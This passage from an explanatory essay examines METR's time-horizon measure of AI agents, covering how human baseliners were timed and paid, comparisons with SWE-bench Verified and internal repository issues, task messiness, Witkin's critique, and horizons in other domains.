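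On HCAST, Kwa and colleagues recorded average success rates of 30% for GPT-4o, 38% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46% for the upgraded one, 54% for o1 and 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The success rate rose in nearly even steps across these five models, while the time horizon grew more than sixfold, doubling with roughly every ten percentage points. The growth is exponential when measured in human working time, but it doesn't mean that the models became six times as capable in any other sense.

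The shortage of tasks is the stronger complaint, and one of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that it was near the top of the list of ways people misread time horizons. It affects the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet less than its successors, because half an hour is below the range where tasks are scarce. It matters more for the 122-day rate from this model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for every later point in the forecast. TH1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but METR has timed people on only five of them and relies on estimates of the human time for the other 26.

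## What half an hour of human work means

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's time horizon depends directly on the human completion times METR assigned to its tasks. If every person had taken twice as long, the success curve would have kept its shape and the horizon would have been 58 minutes instead of 29.

### How METR timed people

The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the HCAST tasks, they worked in the same software environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. Kwa and colleagues collected 286 successful attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. They give total attempts as 558 in one place and 454 in another, so people succeeded between half and two-thirds of the time.

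*Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique from January 2026, describes how METR paid its baseliners. They received $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. Anyone who completed a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate for the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person also got a bonus of their full rate for that time. For someone on $80 an hour and a task that took 30 minutes on average, the bonuses would be $20 and $40.

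When several people completed a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of 15 and 60 minutes is 30 minutes, while the ordinary average is 37.5. METR chose the geometric mean because it predicted the models' results better. An ordinary average would have made the human times about 25% longer.

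METR's researchers estimated how long 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks take people, because nobody had completed those tasks under the proper conditions. They based these estimates on informal test runs and on similar tasks that people had completed. The estimates could be too long or too short.

### Errors in both directions

METR calculated human times from successful attempts only, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish a task in 40 minutes and a third gives up after two hours, METR counts it as a 40-minute task. A model that fails the task is then recorded as failing a 40-minute task, which makes its horizon too short. The effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. METR left the failures out because many had causes that don't apply to a model. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason,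 perhaps because they were bored. The pay scheme also rewarded making a quick guess or giving up early to move on to a task with better expected earnings.

The baseliners' skill probably shortened the times too. Kwa and colleagues think the baseliners were much better than the average software engineer. Engineers at the leading AI companies would be faster still.

Their unfamiliarity with the tasks had the opposite effect. An employee who fixes a bug usually knows the program already, while a baseliner starts from the instructions. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The share is probably smaller on half-hour tasks, because longer tasks don't need proportionally longer instructions. Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their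 time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to set up port forwarding, which redirects network traffic. METR now says that its human times are probably longer than an expert would need.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the baseliners themselves. They had expected something near eight hours, because they paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider the result artificially low because so many of the failures seemed to come from the pay scheme. The ratio of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29 minutes to the baseliners' 90 therefore doesn't show that the model was a third as capable as a professional.

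### The same model on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues repeated their calculation on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of problem reports from open-source projects, using published results for six models. The upgraded model's horizon was 16.88 minutes.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.42 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.56 | 1.18 |
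| GPT-4o | 9.17 | 5.96 |
| Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.22 | 5.91 |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.98 | 16.88 |
| o1 | 39.21 | 51.21 |

Much of the difference comes from the human times. The benchmark's annotators estimated, without timing anyone, how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. They chose one of four ranges, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. METR converted these ranges to single figures of 3.9 minutes, 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours.

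To check the annotations, METR had baseliners attempt six of the problems. The annotators had estimated that four of them would take under 15 minutes, but these took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the assumed 3.9 minutes. The other two, estimated at one to four hours, took between two and three hours, close to the assumed two hours.

The annotated times are therefore much too short for the easiest problems and about right for harder ones, at least for people new to the code. This shortens the horizons of weak models most, because the easiest problems are the ones they can sometimes solve, and so progress looks faster than it was. On SWE-bench Verified the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

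The 16.88-minute figure is also less precise than it looks. METR gave no problem a time between 3.9 and 30 minutes, so the figure is interpolated on a curve between two groups of problems. More accurate times for the easiest group would raise the figure, but four timed problems are too few to show by how much.

### Six issues from METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real work. They took five recent issues (requests for a fix or an improvement) from one of METR's internal code repositories, and split one in two because it described two separate jobs. The repository's maintainers scored the solutions by hand, as they would a colleague's. A solution got 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

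| Issue | Maintainer's time (minutes) | Baseliner's time (minutes) | Upgraded model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 (scored 0.25) | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 | not timed | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 (slightly different version) | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | not timed | 0 |
| 11 | 5 | 93 (scored 0.75) | 0 |

The baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. They often didn't know the tools and asked, for example, what DVC (a program for managing data) was. The models had this knowledge but struggled with the wider context of the code. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer wrote them in under five minutes, but none of the three models completed the issue in about 30 runs.

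The models' results fit the baseliners' times better than the maintainers' times. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a combined score of 1.45 on the four issues that both groups attempted. A rough calculation with its 29-minute horizon and the illustrative slope of 0.6 used earlier predicts a score of about 3.0 from the maintainers' times and 1.1 from the baseliners' times.

This is the main reason to read the half hour as the time a newcomer would need. METR recommends thinking of its human times as those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, who has the skills but doesn't know the project. A maintainer would probably need more than the two to six minutes you get by dividing 29 minutes by 18 and by 5. METR designed its main tasks to need little background, so an insider's advantage should be smaller on them than on issues from a working repository.

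Six issues are too few to show whether the maintainers' or the baseliners' prediction is more accurate. If the model had succeeded on one more of the four shared issues, its score would have risen to 2.45, closer to the maintainers' prediction than to the baseliners'. Repeating the runs helps little because they mostly end the same way. All the issues also come from a single repository. The range of 5 to 18 comes from four comparisons, and in two of them the baseliner's solution didn't get full marks.

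### Messier tasks

Real work is often vague, and mistakes in it can be hard to undo. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 such "messiness" factors. They include a changing environment, a limited resource that the agent can use up, and the lack of any way to check an answer. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, and none had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

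Among tasks of the same length, each additional factor lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. If the effect is the same at every length, a model with a 50% success rate on the average half-hour task would have a success rate of about 11% on a half-hour task with eight factors. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained. The list of factors is somewhat biased against the models, because the researchers chose factors partly for their expected effect on AI performance.

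Models improved at about the same rate on cleaner and messier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023. This supports the doubling trend more than the half-hour figure. But none of the tasks was as messy as a research paper, so progress on such work could be slower.

Making a task messier can make it slower for people but easier for a model. In one HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in a folder of documents. Kwa and colleagues replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removed the name of the report from the question. The baseliners' time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without that clue, it searched more widely.

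### Witkin's critique and Kwa's caveats

Witkin concludes from problems like these that the METR graph "cannot be saved". He objects, among other things, that METR recruited baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. About 140 people made 563 attempts on the full HCAST collection, and the tasks in the time-horizon study had roughly three successful attempts each. Witkin argues that so few people from one social circle can't represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans".

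Witkin also objects to paying people by the hour in a study of how long they take. The success bonus didn't depend on an individual's speed, and only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus, so most people would have earned more on a task by working slowly. That would make the human times too long. The incentive to work slowly is weaker if a baseliner who finishes early can start another paid task. Kwa and colleagues thought their scheme encouraged people to hurry or give up, but neither they nor Witkin measured the effect.

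Some models may also have seen the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the study and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks.

Witkin's strongest evidence that the human times are inflated is the gap between baseliners' and maintainers' times, but the issues used in that comparison needed far more background than HCAST tasks do. Witkin also notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and suggests making that the headline result. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, which partly explains the low success rate.

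The usual defence of METR's chart is that errors in the human times affect all models equally and so don't change the trend. Witkin replies that specialists might be much faster than METR's baseliners on long tasks but hardly faster on very short ones. If specialists needed only 12 minutes for tasks that took baseliners an hour, and the shortest times were correct, the trend from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would span about 8.5 doublings instead of 10.8, and the doubling time would be about nine months instead of seven. Such an error would only slow the trend, but a fivefold error at half an hour would reduce the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon to six minutes.

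Witkin is right that METR calculated its confidence intervals as if the human times were exact. Kwa and colleagues separately tested the trend by multiplying each task's time by a random factor, and the trend barely changed. But random errors largely cancel out across many tasks, and this test can't detect a bias that affects all the times.

METR didn't comment on Witkin's article before publication. On 22 January 2026, METR published a note by Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, on the measure's limitations, which raises some of the same points. Kwa estimates that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Task selection is another concern, because METR mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. Tasks that a program can score also resemble the exercises companies use to train their models, so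 models tend to look better on them than they are at real work.

Kwa warns that people can't necessarily hand a model every task shorter than its horizon. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially when the result is hard to check. Kwa still stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months.

### Other kinds of work

All the evidence so far concerns software and closely related research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar calculation to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, the leading models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, similar to those on METR's own tasks. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a half-hour horizon in software would correspond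 to 17 to 44 seconds of computer use. Poor control of the mouse may explain part of the gap. The ratio is approximate because the human times for many of these benchmarks are rough estimates.

A time horizon makes little sense for work that gets only slightly harder as it gets longer, such as answering questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its accuracy would not fall to 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The factor is about 1.8 on METR's own tasks.

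Ordinary office work may fail that test too. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, covering answers by 41 models to tasks based on the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. On the illustrative curve for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tenfold increase from half an hour to five hours lowers the success rate from 50% to 12%.

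Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.27 for each tenfold increase in human time, compared with −1.08 when they applied the same formula to METR's data. With a slope of −0.27, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.08, far below METR's cutoff. A 50% horizon calculated from such a shallow curve would be very long and unstable. For example, a model that succeeds on 60% of 90-minute tasks would still succeed on half of 47-hour tasks.

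Mertens and colleagues looked for reasons why their slope was shallower than METR's. Dropping the shortest tasks from METR's data changed its slope only to −0.99. Errors in the reported times could flatten their curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the whole difference. The researchers think the most likely reason is the kind of task, since theirs are more open-ended and METR's mostly have a definite right answer. Subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference, because their slope for computer and mathematical occupations was also shallow, at −0.29.

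The format of their study may have contributed. The models received all the information they needed in the prompt and wrote a single answer of at most 700 words, without opening files or running programs. The tasks therefore lacked much of what makes a long software task difficult, such as finding a fault and testing a repair. The raters also estimated how long each task would take, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks.

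Human time is a much better guide to difficulty in software. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks only from which models solved them, and found that it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time (R² of 0.81). The tasks took people from seconds to many hours, and the relation is much weaker in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They then used the relation to predict human times for a set of cybersecurity contests. For 92% of the problems they analysed, the prediction was between half and twice the time the first human team took. On GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, models' success fell more gradually with estimated human time than on METR's tasks.
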